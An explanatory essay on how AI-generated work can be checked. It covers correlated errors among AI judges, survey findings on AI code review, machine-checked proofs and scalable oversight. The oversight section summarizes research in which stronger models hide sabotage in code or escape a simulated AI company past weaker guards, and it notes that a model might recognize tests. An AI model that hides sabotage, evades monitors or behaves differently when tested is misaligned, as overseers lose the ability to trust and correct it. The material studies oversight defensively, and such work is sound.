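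Several researchers have measured how often AI judges make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together the nine gave about as much information as two independent judges. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the judges' errors were independent, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

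Ten judges did slightly better in a study by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for J judges with an average correlation r gives the same result:

independent judges = J / [1 + (J − 1) × r]

As J grows, this approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. This may be because good models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard cases. A checker bought from another company may therefore be less independent than the buyer expects.

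A checker's agreement with the author matters more than its agreement with other checkers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake themselves. They overrated models less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company or family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same problem when one GPT model grades clinical text written by another, since both may lack the relevant fact.

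Changing the type of checker doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster AI judge and found that both made mistakes on the same cases. Passing cases from one to the other helped little. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, or unwritten grading conventions. Disagreement among the human raters may also have contributed, in which case some of the "errors" were matters of opinion.

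These experiments mostly concern short judgments about text, so they don't give a value of s for code review. A software team can estimate its own value of s by having people examine a random sample of the changes that the AI checker passed. The team can also use checks that don't depend on a model's assessment, such as running the code.

### What developers say about AI reviewers

*Level Up!*, a November 2026 study by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is the largest account of AI review at work. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and collected 2,590 usable survey responses there in July and August. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and most of those used it at least half the time. Yet 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier.

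*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found that none of four measures of exposure to AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

This could be true even if AI review helps. Suppose one developer has 20 hours of reviews a week and adopts an AI tool that cuts them to 15, while another has 8 hours and doesn't use the tool. The first developer still has more trouble keeping up, although the tool saved her five hours. The interviews suggest that developers often adopt AI review because they have so much to review. One built a review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews.

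The result is still evidence that AI review isn't enough to solve the problem, because its users weren't keeping up comfortably. To measure how much it helps, a company would have to give the tools to randomly chosen teams and compare their waiting times and missed errors with those of other teams.

Of the developers, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said that it had improved the speed. But 54% said that the AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that their own review was too shallow after relying on AI. Over a quarter said that the comments were often hard or slow to verify. An AI reviewer may save its user a search for errors, but she also has to check each comment it posts.

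Asked for the two most helpful changes that didn't involve the reviewer's own use of AI, developers most often chose these:

| Change | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 19% |
| Management encourages review | 16% |
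| Authors submit only changes that are ready to merge | 15% |

Most of these process changes give the author more of the work or make each review easier. Context about intent matters more now because 49% of respondents said authors were unable to explain their code changes more often than before AI, while 26% said less often. Among uses of AI, developers also gave high ratings to repeated passes or several AI reviewers, though some interviewees noticed that the agents caught the same issues. All these ratings are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether the process changes shortened queues or caught more errors.

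In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about agents that check themselves. The worry is still reasonable, because an agent that misunderstood a task while writing the code may misunderstand it again while reviewing.

Most respondents (82%) said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying flags removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the AI reviewer missed. Only 22% said that their organizations track the defects that reach users.

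### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification avoids the problem of trusting an AI reviewer. It requires a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step of the proof. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical and doesn't depend on whether its author was careful or honest. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if an AI system writes an invalid proof, the checker will reject it and the system will have to try again.

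Mathematics gives an idea of how much human time this saves. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and experts needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete proof in 11 days in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than any person could review, but people mainly need to confirm that the final statement and its definitions correctly express Fermat's theorem.

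In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied the method to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project took a few weeks, whereas such work had previously taken experts years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by feeding programs many unusual inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need about a hundred working years to read the 180 million lines of proofs.

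Each OSS-Fuzz test runs part of a library and looks for a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 such tests into claims that the compiled test program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs of these claims cover all of those inputs, while an ordinary test can try only some. Rocq, another proof checker, verified the proofs.

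The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and only to the parts of each library that the tests use. It also doesn't establish that the library does its job, so an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could pass. Most software has no ready-made statement of what it is supposed to do. "Does not crash" was a convenient property because nearly every program should have it and people had already written the tests.

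The model of the computer that a proof relies on can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, with 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of source code. The researchers write that "we do not have to inspect the proofs", because the proof assistant Rocq checks them. They found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in their model of the processor.

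### Is it the right property?

A valid proof can establish almost nothing if the specification is weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is zero or more. The program returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7, and the verifier still accepts the program.

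Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier system in which an AI model writes code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had mainly checked that the code was well formed and would finish running. Reading "99% verified" as "99% correct" would therefore be a serious mistake. The earlier system had not prompted the model for such statements, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report the acceptance rate, not the system.

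Their own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 15% on another. AI agents wrote both the specifications and the code, so a misunderstood task could lead to a wrong specification and a program that met it. A failed test doesn't always prove that the specification was wrong, but the most likely explanation is errors shared by the specification and the code, which a proof checker can't detect.

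People therefore have to review specifications instead of code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a company that sells verification, say that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar project in which the main human bottleneck was the set of definitions that people must audit by hand. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the company spent most of its time making them legible. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) similarly had AI agents write the proofs for parts of a data-compression library while people kept control of the specifications.

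The new queue can be much shorter, because one specification may cover many versions of the code. Suppose a careful review of a specification takes eight hours and an ordinary review of a code change takes half an hour. If the specification covers everything the reviewer would have looked for, it saves time after 16 changes. The saving shrinks if the software's purpose keeps changing, since each new purpose needs a new specification. Nobody knows how to write a specification for much of the work that people hand to AI, such as advice or hiring decisions.

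### Can a weaker judge oversee a stronger model?

Without a proof, somebody has to judge the work, and the judge may be less capable than the work's author. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods that researchers have proposed for this, including debate and having a model criticize its own answers. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, chooses between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognize it once the opposing system points it out.

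Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. They rated AI models with Elo scores, the system used for chess players, and had them play games in which one model tries to get past another that acts as a guard. If the intruder's score in the game is G points higher than the guard's, the guard wins with probability

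1 / (1 + 10^(G/400))

The guard wins half its games when the scores are equal, about one in 11 when it trails by 400 points, and about one in 100 when it trails by 800.

A gap in general ability doesn't translate directly into a gap in a particular game. In debate, a more capable judge did better, while more capable debaters gained little because their opponents improved too. When a model had to hide malicious behaviour in code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced sabotage that worked at all. At a general gap of 400 points, the overseer's chance of success, estimated from the fitted curves, is 52% in debate, about 10% in the code game, 14% in a game of hidden identities and 9% in a simulated escape from an AI company. All four chances fall further as the gap widens.

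These percentages come from models that newer ones have long overtaken, and from games that are simpler than real oversight. The researchers admit, for example, that people could often spot the sabotaged code easily. The differences between the games are more useful than the percentages. Overseers should choose tasks where extra ability helps the judge more than it helps the model under review.

Engels and colleagues also calculate whether overseers can bridge a large capability gap in small steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of success, a chain of five succeeds 59% of the time and a chain of ten succeeds 35% of the time. Beyond some number of steps, adding more makes the chain less reliable.

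Shared errors are a problem here too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) considers a judge who is weaker than both of her AI advisers. It assumes that she almost always accepts an answer they agree on. This is sensible for a weak judge, but it leaves disagreement as her only warning. If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If they share half of their errors, both are wrong in at least 5% of cases, and the judge will usually accept those answers.

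### Slow checks and impossible checks

AI output can go unchecked because checking takes too long or because nobody can tell whether the output is right. Both problems can look like a shortage of reviewers, but adding reviewing capacity solves only the first.

Suppose 1,000 items contain 20 errors that any reviewer would find by spending an hour on the item, and 20 others that no reviewer would recognize in any amount of time. A team with 500 hours finds about 10 of the recognizable errors, and a team with 1,000 hours finds all 20. Even a team with 10,000 hours finds none of the others. That team has no backlog and has approved every item, but 2% of the items are still wrong.

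Engels and colleagues' model includes a similar limit. Below some minimum of general ability, a player has no useful skill in a game, and small gains in ability make no difference. A toddler never wins at chess, to use their example, and adding more toddlers wouldn't help.

Experts could follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they needed months to check it, and a computer can now do that work. By contrast, adding testers can't confirm that a model would behave as well outside its tests, because it might recognize every test they run. Other checks have to wait for results. If an AI system recommends a drug policy whose effects will take ten years to appear, faster reviewers can't check those effects any sooner.

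An organization can test whether its reviewers lack time or ability by planting errors and giving some reviewers several times as long as usual. If those reviewers catch many more errors than the others, the organization needs more capacity. If they catch no more, it needs better methods or more capable judges. The test isn't perfect, because someone has to understand an error to plant it, and the worst errors may be ones that nobody understands yet.

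Better AI can make some checks possible that weren't before. But if only an AI system as capable as the work's author can judge the work, people have to trust that system, and it may have the author's blind spots. A safer approach is to require work in a form that weaker checkers can test, as formal verification does. Where that isn't possible, an organization can still use AI for decisions it could reverse after discovering an error.
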